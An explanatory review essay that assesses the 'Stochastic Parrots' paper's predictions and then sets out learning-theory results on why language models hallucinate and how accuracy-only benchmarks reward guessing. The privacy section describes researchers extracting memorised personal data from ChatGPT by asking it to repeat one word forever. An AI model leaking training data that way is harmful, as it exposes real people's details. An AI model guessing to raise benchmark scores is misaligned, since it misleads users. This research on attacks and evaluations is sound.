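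The higher figure is from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends. Epoch AI started from an estimate that Grok 4 needed 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which draw up to 0.7 kilowatts each. It then adjusted for other equipment, cooling and chips rarely running at full power, and arrived at about 310 gigawatt-hours. Generating that much electricity from natural gas, at 0.49 kg of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour, would emit roughly 150,000 tonnes. The chip-hours estimate is based on vague public statements by xAI, so it is not surprising that the two emissions estimates differ by a factor of two.

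These numbers count against the optimism of some engineers. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reported that best practice could cut the emissions from training a model of Transformer quality 65-fold within two years. Such savings are real, but developers have used cheaper computation to train much bigger models. Figures for single models can't settle the title's forecast, which concerns training as a whole, but they show no sign of a plateau.

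Something similar has happened with the energy used to run models. Bender and colleagues noted that this could greatly exceed the energy used for training, and Patterson and colleagues agreed, citing Nvidia's estimate that 80–90% of machine-learning work is running finished models. The International Energy Agency reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional web search, they would use less than 1% of the electricity data centres now use. But generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query, and these uses are growing quickly.

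In 2021, Patterson and colleagues wrote that the long-feared explosion in data-centre energy use had not happened, citing research that showed a rise of only 6% since 2010 while computing capacity rose 550%. According to the IEA, data-centre electricity use rose 17% in 2025 alone, and use by AI-focused centres rose 50%. The agency expects total use to grow from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, which would be about 3% of the world's electricity.

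Bender and colleagues also asked who would bear the environmental harm. They wrote that the Maldives may be largely under water by 2100 and that floods had just affected 800,000 people in Sudan, yet nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The point about fairness is sound, but AI's share of the damage is small. The IEA expects all data centres, including those not used for AI, to produce about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035.

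The burden on people who live near data centres is easier to trace. The IEA reports growing local opposition and says new centres can raise electricity prices where supply is tight and lower them where there is spare capacity. Epoch AI notes that mobile gas turbines seem to have supplied most of the power for training Grok 4 in Memphis. The site is close to Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood where residents have campaigned against the turbines' pollution. This fits the paper's claim that environmental harm falls first on marginalised communities, although one site can't show a general pattern.

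Bender and colleagues' 2021 warning that computing costs would shut out most researchers has held up best. Their example was architecture search, which cost about $150,000 in computing for each gain of 0.1 on a standard translation score. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million. Of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, companies alone built 87 and universities alone built one.

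### Whose views the training data contain

Bender and colleagues argue that web text, however plentiful, doesn't represent everyone, because each step, from writing online to selecting the training data, leaves some people out.

People in poor countries are less likely to have internet access. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training data by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of the site's US users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that at most 15% were women or girls. Harassment drives some people off large platforms, and the smaller sites they move to attract fewer links, so crawlers are less likely to find those sites.

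Filtering then removes more text. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to select pages that resembled the ones linked from Reddit. For its Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, Google discarded any page containing one of about 400 listed words, most of them sexual. The list includes "twink", a slang term among gay men, so the filter would remove ordinary conversation on gay websites along with pornography.

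This is good evidence that the data are skewed towards certain writers. Bender and colleagues also conclude that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the data than in the population. That doesn't follow from the writers' age and sex alone, since young men hold a wide range of views.

Later evidence supports the general worry better than this specific claim. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to US opinion poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. The models matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly. This fits the parrots paper, which gave older bloggers as an example of a community that crawlers miss. But models that had been through preference training tended to lean left. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that all leading models had leaned left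 and blamed the text available online. Post-training can evidently move a model's opinions far from those in its web data, and Bender and colleagues wrote before post-training became standard for chatbots.

Bender and colleagues also feared "value-lock", in which a model trained on old text keeps repeating attitudes that society has left behind. Their example was the Black Lives Matter movement, during which Wikipedia's editors rewrote and added articles about earlier police killings. A model trained before then would have learned the older accounts. They thought even large companies probably could not afford to retrain often enough to keep up.

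"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was wrong to expect that cost would keep companies from retraining their models often. Companies kept paying as costs rose, and Stanford HAI counted 19 notable models from OpenAI in 2025 alone. Not all of these will have been trained from scratch, but few people now rely on a model that is several years old. A related worry remains, because a protest that no journalist covers will be missing from new training data as well as old.

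### Documentation debt

Bender and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for a dataset that nobody documented when collecting it and that has since become too large to document. Without documentation, they write, nobody can look for the causes of a model's faults or hold anyone responsible for them. They propose that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as they can document.

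Developers have done the opposite, training on more data and disclosing less about it. GPT-3's training set, at 570 gigabytes, was among the largest in 2021. According to Stanford HAI, leading models now learn from tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of the datasets for several of their largest models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models from 2025 without their training code.

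The paper attributes missing documentation of training data mainly to the data's size, but secrecy now matters at least as much. A company can easily count its tokens, so if it withholds the total, it does so by choice. Either way, outsiders have more trouble distinguishing errors copied from the training data from invented ones.

Some evidence also suggests that careful data selection can replace size, as Bender and colleagues hoped. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) than Grok 4. Stanford HAI reports that it does about as well on several benchmarks, and credits removing duplicates and other work on data quality. The result may not hold on other benchmarks, and the largest companies have not followed the institute's example.

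### Bias in what models write

People's writing reveals their attitudes, and a model trained on it learns these patterns. The parrots paper gives examples such as "woman doctor", which implies that doctors are normally men, the word "tantrum" for a woman's complaint about sexism, and racial slurs. A filter can catch the slurs but not an ordinary word like "tantrum" used to belittle someone.

By 2021 there was already good evidence that models absorb such patterns. Ben Hutchinson and colleagues found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Samuel Gehman and colleagues found that models such as GPT-3 could produce abusive text even from harmless prompts. They also found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites in GPT-2's training data, which is relevant to false statements as well as bias.

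Bias has persisted since the paper appeared. Bender's list of press coverage, *Media*, links to a 2024 Bloomberg investigation that found racial bias when OpenAI's GPT acted as a recruiter. This is the type of harm Bender and colleagues considered especially serious, because a rejected applicant never sees the biased output. The list also includes a July 2025 Indian Express article about Grok praising Adolf Hitler. xAI blamed a change that had made Grok echo users' extremist posts, so Grok's training data were not the only cause.

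Bender and colleagues also predicted that models would amplify bias, producing output more biased than the text they learned from. Testing this requires measuring both the training data and the output, which only the developer can do for most leading models. Measuring the output is also difficult. Bender and colleagues point out that a widely used tool for scoring abusive language gave higher scores to sentences merely because they mentioned a marginalised group.

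### Propaganda, private data and recycled text

Propagandists don't need their text to be true, so hallucination doesn't make a language model less useful to them. Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse got GPT-3 to write like a believer in conspiracy theories. Bender and colleagues suggested that extremists could fill message boards with such text, so that potential recruits would think they had found many like-minded people.

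Propagandists did take up the technology. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that used its models, and that none appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion and can only count the campaigns it detects, but the finding suggests that writing the text was never the hardest part of propaganda. The study of GPT-3 showed what a recruiter could produce but did not test whether anyone would join. A more ordinary prediction in the same passage of the stochastic-parrots paper, that people would use models to write term papers, has plainly come true.

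The privacy warning already had strong evidence behind it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had shown that suitable prompts could make GPT-2 output personal details from its training data word for word, and that larger models were more vulnerable. Bender and colleagues added that this is harmful even if the details were already online, because it gives people another way to find them.

In 2023, some of the same researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained not to reveal it. They asked it to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began to output memorised text instead. With about $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 passages, some containing real people's contact details. OpenAI then blocked this method, but the experiment showed that post-training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. A model can therefore reproduce some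 of its training data exactly and still invent details it never learned, such as a person's birthday.

Finally, Bender and colleagues predicted that text from one generation of models would end up in the training data of the next and pass on its stereotypes. Other researchers later worried more about "model collapse", in which models get worse when trained on each other's output. According to Stanford HAI's summary of this research, performance can collapse if synthetic text replaces human text, but not if enough human text remains. Developers now add synthetic text on purpose, and mixing it with human text can make training five to ten times faster, although the finished model is no better than one trained on human text alone.

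None of that research tests the concern raised in the paper, since a model could perform well on benchmarks and still inherit stereotypes. It could also inherit false statements. If a chatbot invents a fact and someone publishes it, a later model may learn it from what looks like an independent source. Wikipedia, a standard source of training data, banned AI-generated text from its articles in March 2026.

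### What became of the recommendations

Bender and colleagues asked researchers to weigh a project's financial cost and environmental impact before starting it, to choose and document their data, and to review risks before development. For the review they suggested a "pre-mortem", a business exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. They also wanted researchers to identify the people who might be harmed and involve them early, and they raised the possibility of watermarking synthetic text so that it could be detected.

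A few developers have reported their models' environmental impact. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) puts the emissions of Mistral Large 2 at 20,400 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, including training, 18 months of use and the manufacture of servers. A reply of about a page emits 1.14 grams. Mistral AI suggests that reporting such figures could become mandatory. But it published its own after building the model, and Bender and colleagues wanted developers to consider environmental impact when deciding whether to build one.

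The law has moved furthest on documentation. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. They must also record each model's known or estimated energy use, although only regulators can request that record. These rules reverse some of the secrecy, but readers can learn little from a list of domains about whose views the text contains, and the Act does not limit developers to data they can document.

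The paper's call for review before development has had less influence. Large developers publish safety documents, such as OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, but these describe tests on a model that already exists. Bender and colleagues also asked for special caution with programs that imitate people, calling work on them "a bright line in ethical AI development". The industry ignored this request and made humanlike conversation its main product.

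### What the paper left out

The paper has almost nothing on the workers who label data and rate answers. Bender has since written about them. Her 2026 encyclopedia article on artificial intelligence lists the exploitation of data workers among the harms of trying to turn all human experience into data, and a 2025 excerpt from her book with Alex Hanna is titled "The hidden labor that makes AI work". The omission also matters for accuracy, because preference training depends on these workers' ratings.

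A larger gap, given how people now use chatbots, is that Bender and colleagues paid little attention to people who ask an honest question and believe a false answer. They concentrated on biased text and deliberate misuse, and their only developed example of a factual error misleading an innocent reader is mistranslation. They considered people asking a model for tax-avoidance advice, but assumed these users would know the answer was "synthetic and therefore not credible" and would use it only as a clue for further searching.

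## Mathematical theory: why next-word prediction produces falsehoods

The stochastic-parrots argument can't be used to predict how often a model will be wrong, but learning theory, the mathematics of what a program can infer from examples, sometimes can. Kalai and colleagues published a general result of this kind as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. They proved that generating valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid text. If nothing in the training data helps a model tell true statements from false ones, pretraining will push it to produce false ones, even if the data contain no errors.

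The result also helps explain why false output reads so well. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model can easily learn that "Greetings. How can I help?" is valid and "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is not. No pattern connects a stranger's name with a birthday, so the model learns how to phrase a statement about a birthday without learning the right date.

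### The "is it valid?" task

Kalai and colleagues consider a set of plausible texts, such as short statements about people's birthdays. They divide it into a set *V* of valid texts and a set *E* of errors, which contain |*V*| and |*E*| texts. They assume that the training text contains no errors, so its probability distribution, *p*, gives all its probability to *V*. A pretrained model is another distribution, *q*, over the same texts. Its error rate, err, is the total probability that *q* gives to *E*.

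Suppose a program sees one text at a time and must decide whether it is valid. Half the texts are valid ones drawn from *p*, and the other half are errors, all equally likely. Let *m* be the share of texts that the program misclassifies. Flipping a coin gives an *m* of 1/2.

Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. The rule is to answer "valid" if that probability is above 1/|*E*| and "error" if it is not. This threshold is the probability each error would have if the model produced nothing but errors, all equally often. The theorem then states:

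err ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the probability threshold 1/|*E*|. If *A* is the set of texts to which the model assigns a probability above this threshold, then δ = |*q*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)|, the gap between how often the model produces such texts and how often they occur in the training distribution.

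The classifier can go wrong by accepting errors or by rejecting valid texts. Errors and valid texts each make up half the test, so 2*m* is the share of errors it accepts plus the share of valid texts it rejects.

Suppose the classifier accepts 10% of the errors. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|*E*|, so they must make up at least 10% of its output. Suppose the classifier also rejects 30% of the valid text. Then about 30% of the model's output must fall below the threshold, give or take δ. Valid texts can account for only a little of this, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each has a probability of no more than 1/|*E*|. The rest must be errors. Here 2*m* is 40%, so the model's error rate is at least 40% minus |*V*|/|*E*| and δ.

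The theorem has to hold for models that never make errors, such as one that only repeats documents from its training data. This model gives no probability to valid texts it hasn't seen, so it misclassifies them in the test, which raises *m*. But δ rises enough to offset this, because the model produces familiar texts more often than they really occur, and the lower bound falls to zero or below. The same happens with a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. Pretraining aims to match the distribution of the text, and both models avoid errors by failing to do so.

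### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The theorem implies little about a model with a large δ, so it is useful only if pretraining makes δ small. Developers usually pretrain a model by minimising cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *q*(*x*) over training texts *x*. The loss is low when the model gives those texts high probability.

Suppose the texts in *A* make up 60% of the training distribution but 70% of the model's output, so that δ is 0.10. One correction is to multiply the model's probability for every text in *A* by a factor *s*, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. An *s* of about 0.64 reduces *A*'s share of the output to 60% and lowers the loss.

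The same correction works in general. It changes the loss by −*p*(*A*) log *s* + log(*s q*(*A*) + 1 − *q*(*A*)). At *s* = 1, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this expression is *q*(*A*) − *p*(*A*), which equals δ up to sign. If δ is not zero, some small change in *s* will reduce the loss, so training has not reached a minimum.

This argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to make such a correction and that training gets close to a minimum. Both assumptions are plausible for a large network, but neither has been proved. OpenAI's preprint supports the argument with a chart of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions, which was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training. The condition is weak, because a model that gave every possible text the same probability would have a δ of zero even though it contained no information about the world.

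In the preprint's account, next-word prediction leads to falsehoods because it is a way of fitting the distribution of the training text, not because the model writes one word at a time and has to continue after an opening such as "Adam Kalai was born on". Any distribution over whole documents can also be written as a series of next-word probabilities, and the theorem applies to any model that fits the distribution of its training text, however it produces the words.

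### Facts that appear only once

Getting a number from the theorem requires an estimate of *m*, which is easiest to make for arbitrary facts, those that no rule connects to anything else. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already studied such facts in a simpler setting without questions or "I don't know" responses. Their example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A model can usefully predict "sandwich" after "tuna", but if it makes up posts like this, nearly all of them will be false.

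Alan Turing devised a way to estimate, from the training sample alone, how much such material a model has never seen. An example removed from the sample would be new to someone who had seen all the others only if it appeared exactly once. The share of examples that appear once therefore estimates what statisticians call the missing mass, the chance that the next example will be new.

Kalai and colleagues adapt this to questions and answers. Their singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. "I don't know" doesn't count as an answer. They assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions.

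The proof depends on a simple observation. Training cannot be influenced by an answer that is missing from the data, so the answer might as well be drawn at random after training has finished. On average, the classifier then does no better than a coin flip on questions the data never answered. This makes 2*m* at least roughly equal to the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. With a probability of at least 99%:

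err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here |*E*| is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with *N* allows for chance variation in a finite sample.

For birthdays in a fixed format, each person has 364 wrong dates. Suppose the singleton rate is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, so δ is zero. The bound depends heavily on how many birthday statements the training data contain.

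| | 10,000 statements | 100 million statements |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Subtract 2/364 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Subtract finite-sample term | 90.3% | 1.5% |
| Lower bound on error rate | −70.8% | 18.0% |

A negative bound is useless, since no error rate can be below zero. The model with 10,000 statements may still make many errors, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. With these figures, the bound rises above zero at about 330,000 statements. The supplement to the *Nature* paper derives a slightly smaller finite-sample term, 6 ln(300*N*)/√*N*, before rounding it up. The unrounded term would give 89.5% and 1.4%, so the rounding makes almost no difference.

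Kalai and colleagues also prove that the lower bound is close to the best possible. They describe a simple calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses at random among the possible answers to other questions. With 100 million statements, its error rate would be at most 20.1%, which is only slightly above the lower bound.

The singleton rate is a share of training statements, not of people. A million statements of Einstein's birthday count a million times in *N*, and questions about him have the same weight in the error rate. If users ask mostly about obscure people, a model can be wrong far more than 20% of the time.

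The simple model also shows why having "I don't know" in the training text doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated model gives that response as often as the people who wrote the text did, and their uncertainty about a birthday doesn't depend on whether the date appears in the model's training text.

### Invented references and miscounted letters

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but the singleton account explains them poorly. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a paper nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes. Few papers are therefore singletons, and their theorem gives no statistical reason for a model to invent titles. They suggest that a network may lack the capacity to store every title as well as everything else it must learn. A model may also invent a title because no valid one exists, as when a user asks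 for a paper proving something that no paper has proved.

Kalai and colleagues' more general theorem covers another kind of error, where a pattern exists but the model is not good enough to capture it. The preprint's example is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and chatbots from Meta and Anthropic did similarly badly, with some answers as high as 7. Counting letters follows a simple rule, so missing facts can't explain these errors. Part of the difficulty is that the model receives the word in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

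Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from only the two words before it. They are simple enough that one can prove they must make errors. Suppose a trigram model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both openings end in "out of", so the model must treat them alike. If it chooses "her mind" 70% of the time, it is wrong 30% of the time for the first opening and 70% for the second. The average error rate is 50%, whatever the model's preference.

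For questions with one right answer and *C* choices, Kalai and colleagues prove that err ≥ 2(1 − 1/*C*) × opt, where opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can reach on the "is it valid?" task. For the trigram model, opt is 1/2 and *C* is 2, so the error rate is again at least 50%. This bound has no calibration term. More training data would not help the trigram model, but a model that looked further back would solve the problem. This differs from the case of a birthday that was never in the data, which no improvement in design can recover.

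The preprint discusses other causes more briefly. Models copy false statements from their training text, and they make errors on problems that are too hard to compute, such as breaking a secure code. They can also make errors on questions unlike those in their training data. The preprint's example is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be rare in training text and which some models may answer incorrectly.

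### An experimental check

Testing the singleton bound requires knowing exactly what is in the training data, so Miao and Kearns (2025) built their own datasets for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on lists from the film database IMDb. Each list gave an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A typical hallucination would be a list that names Christopher Nolan as the director of *Dune: Part Two*.

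Each model trained on 10,000 entries and then generated 10,000 more. Miao and Kearns varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often entries were repeated. As the singleton rate increased, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The singleton rate alone was therefore not a lower bound on the hallucination rate. The theorem subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, and miscalibration also rose as singletons became more common.

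Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small neural language models on 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. Lower rates consistently led to fewer hallucinations. This supports the predicted direction of the effect, but they did not strictly test the inequality, and the exact relationship varied a lot with the model and the data.

They also tested whether making a model less calibrated would reduce hallucination. In one run, with a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each late in training. In T5-Small, a small Google model, miscalibration rose and hallucination fell by about 40%. But in two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Worse calibration therefore makes a lower error rate mathematically possible but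 doesn't ensure it.

The evidence is useful but narrow, because the models were tiny by current standards and the biographies had a fixed set of details. The check was also not fully independent of the theory. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the listed reviewers have the same initials and institutions as those two.

Nobody has published a comparable test on a leading chatbot. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, note that the training data for commercial models are rarely available, and without the data outsiders can't count the singletons.

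### Is hallucination inevitable?

Das and Srivastava show that, in Kalai and Vempala's setting, a model that gives up calibration will still almost always hallucinate unless it only repeats its training data. They assume that at most *K* statements are true and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If *U* is the set of unseen statements, each is true with probability at most *K*/|*U*|, which is tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber truths. A model that ever produces unseen statements will therefore almost certainly produce some false ones.

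The argument depends mainly on its assumption about unseen statements. That assumption is reasonable for statements about sandwiches and birthdays but false for arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to new numbers. The AI-written proofs of 2026 are also correct, though they were absent from the training data. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on whether outputs are true could reduce hallucination while still allowing a model to produce something new.

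Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a much broader claim, using a method that Georg Cantor developed to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. They define truth as a function *f* that gives one correct output for every possible input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with *f* on at least one input. The proof constructs an *f* that defeats every model:

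1. List all the models in some computable collection, at every stage of their training, as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on.
2. List all possible inputs as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on.
3. Let the correct output for *s*₀ be anything except what *h*₀ gives, the correct output for *s*₁ be anything except what *h*₁ gives, and continue down the list.

Every model is now wrong about at least one input. If the correct output for each input also has to differ from the outputs of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many inputs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the same construction to argue that hallucination will persist however large models become.

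The theorem is correct but easy to overstate. The proof defines the true answers after the models are fixed, so that they contradict each model. This shows that each model would be wrong in some possible world, but not that it must be wrong about chemistry or history in this one. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it. That gives good reason to expect failures on problems no program can solve, such as deciding every question of logic, though most people ask other kinds of questions.

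A model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still rarely make errors. If it failed only on questions longer than a million words, for example, hardly anyone would notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough good training data can bring the probability of error as close to zero as desired, if the developer also knows roughly how long the inputs will be. Both theorems can be true at once. However, Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about how the answers to different questions are related, so the training data might need to include examples of nearly every question anyone is likely to ask.

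### Validity against variety

Research on "language generation in the limit" instead assumes that a program sees an endless list of valid strings from an unknown language and gets no feedback on its own output. The program succeeds if, after some point, it produces only new, valid strings, which in this setting means it has stopped hallucinating. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that this is possible for a very wide range of languages, even when the program can never work out which language it is seeing.

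Avoiding invalid strings reduces the variety of what the program can produce. Suppose the valid strings are either all the even numbers or only the multiples of 4, and the program has seen 4, 8 and 12. It can safely continue with 16 and 20, but 6 might be invalid, and seeing more multiples of 4 would never remove that risk. Here the program can keep to multiples of 4 until it sees an even number that isn't one, and then switch to all the even numbers. With infinitely many candidate languages, there may be no rule that works this well. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) defines breadth as covering all the valid strings not yet seen, and studies the trade-off between breadth and validity. According to OpenAI's preprint, this line of work shows that for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid output or miss some valid output.

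*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) extends the setting by allowing a fixed rate of errors. It proves that for every combination of error rate and breadth, some collection of languages permits that combination but nothing stricter. It leaves open when tolerating more errors would give a program more breadth, which a developer would want to know. The literature also mostly ignores limits on computing power, so it offers little evidence about what a real model could do.

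### The reply that a model can abstain

OpenAI's preprint gives a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program could avoid hallucinating entirely by using a question-and-answer database and a calculator to answer questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8", and responding "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI concludes that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Its summary for general readers distinguishes avoiding hallucination from achieving 100% accuracy, which is impossible because some questions have no available answer.

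Xu and colleagues partly accept the point. Their definition counts any output other than the correct one as a hallucination, which, taken literally, includes "I don't know". But they later write that a model that never answers never hallucinates. The real disagreement is over how useful a model can be if it never gives a wrong answer.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, studies hallucination on yes-or-no questions in mathematics. In a standard system of axioms strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof, and others have neither. No program can always stop, answer "yes" to every statement with a proof and answer "no" to every statement with a disproof, even if it may abstain on the rest. A program can search for proofs and disproofs, but there is no general way to determine when it should give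 up. A program that always stops and never answers wrongly must therefore abstain on some statements that have a proof or a disproof. Imamura notes that this worst-case result does not estimate how often real models go wrong.

In the earlier example, a model that declined to answer the 20% of birthday questions it had never seen answered would lose very little accuracy. Random guesses on those questions would be right once in 365 times, so declining would lower its accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points while removing almost all its errors. The model would have to recognise which birthdays it didn't know, and the theorem does not address whether it can.

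### What the theory leaves out

The singleton bound assumes that the answer isn't in the model's input. It therefore doesn't apply when a chatbot finds someone's birthday on a web page and no longer has to rely on its training data. The general theorem still covers models that search, but a model with a reliable page in its input may find it easy to tell the right date from the wrong ones. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors about a supplied document, since a program could in principle check each claim against it. Xu and colleagues likewise accept that part of their argument fails when a model has outside knowledge. Models do misreport documents in practice, but these theorems don't explain why.

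Post-training is also largely outside the theory. It can make δ so large that the lower bound allows any error rate, even zero. The theory can't predict whether a particular training method will then teach a model to decline or to guess more confidently.

The theorems also treat each response as either valid or wrong. A biography with thirty true claims and one false one counts as an error, just like a biography that is false throughout. Long answers look unreliable by this standard. If each of thirty claims had an independent 98% chance of being true, the whole answer would be free of errors only about 55% of the time. Vague answers get no partial credit either. "Sometime in autumn" is true of Kalai's birthday and safer than a specific date, but the singleton model allows only an exact date or "I don't know".

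## Tests of scoring rules: how grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to avoid many false statements by abstaining. But developers who choose models by accuracy have no reason to train for this, because a guess always has a higher expected score than "I don't know", however little the model knows.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues rescored the answers of four leading models that had not been told of a penalty. When they deducted three or nine points for each wrong answer, all four models scored lower than a program that declines every question. It is less clear whether announcing a penalty makes models more careful. Other researchers have found that it often has little effect.

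### Why guessing beats abstaining

OpenAI's preprint proves that abstaining is never the best response under any binary grader, meaning one that gives each response either 1 or 0 and always gives an abstention 0. A model may be unsure which response the grader will accept, but the grader accepts at least one, so some response has a chance *p* above zero of being right. Giving that response earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns none.

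For example, a model that guesses 1,000 birthdays it has no information about will get about three right and 997 wrong. Its accuracy will be about 0.3%, compared with zero for a model that always answers "I don't know", so the guessing model ranks higher.

The proof does not depend on how the model works, so it applies to models that search the web. When a search finds nothing useful, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining. Binary grading also gives no credit for asking what the user meant.

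### The break-even rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), so a model scores best on average by answering above that threshold and abstaining below it.

| Penalty *L* | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score for an answer with a 60% chance |
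|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A penalty of 0 gives accuracy, and a penalty of 1 gives the net score. The preprint calculates the penalty from the threshold *t* as *t*/(1 − *t*). It lists the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but the formula gives 3.

The idea is much older than language models. In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that recognises characters should reject one it can't read clearly, so that a person can look at it. His rule is to reject the character when the probability of the best guess is below 1 − *t*, where *t* depends on the costs of the three outcomes:

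*t* = (cost of rejecting − cost of being right) / (cost of being wrong − cost of being right)

If the loss is 0 for rejecting, −1 for being right and *L* for being wrong, *t* is 1/(1 + *L*). The machine should therefore reject when its probability of being right is below *L*/(1 + *L*), which is the same threshold.

Examiners have used such penalties on people for decades. The preprint lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE tests. The old SAT took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. That put the threshold at 20%, the chance that a blind guess is right. Blind guessing therefore didn't change a student's score on average, but a student who could rule out one option should have guessed.

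The AMC gives 6 points for a right answer, 1.5 for a blank and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting 1.5 from each score gives an equivalent rule that deducts points for errors, with a penalty one third as large as the reward and a confidence threshold of 25%. These exams discourage blind guessing, but their thresholds are far below the confidence a patient would want from medical advice.

### How popular benchmarks treat abstention

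For the preprint, Kalai and colleagues looked up the scoring rules of ten benchmarks. Eight come from two leaderboards, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which each combine several tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, are popular standalone benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | None |
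| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions about form | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | Partial |
| BBH | Reasoning puzzles | None |
| MATH (hardest level) | Competition mathematics | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixing faults in software | None |
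| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | None |

Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades each response from 1 to 10, and according to the preprint, "I don't know" may score below a "fair" response that contains hallucinations. Four of the benchmarks, including WildBench, use a language model as the grader. Such graders sometimes accept a wrong answer that sounds convincing, which rewards guessing even more.

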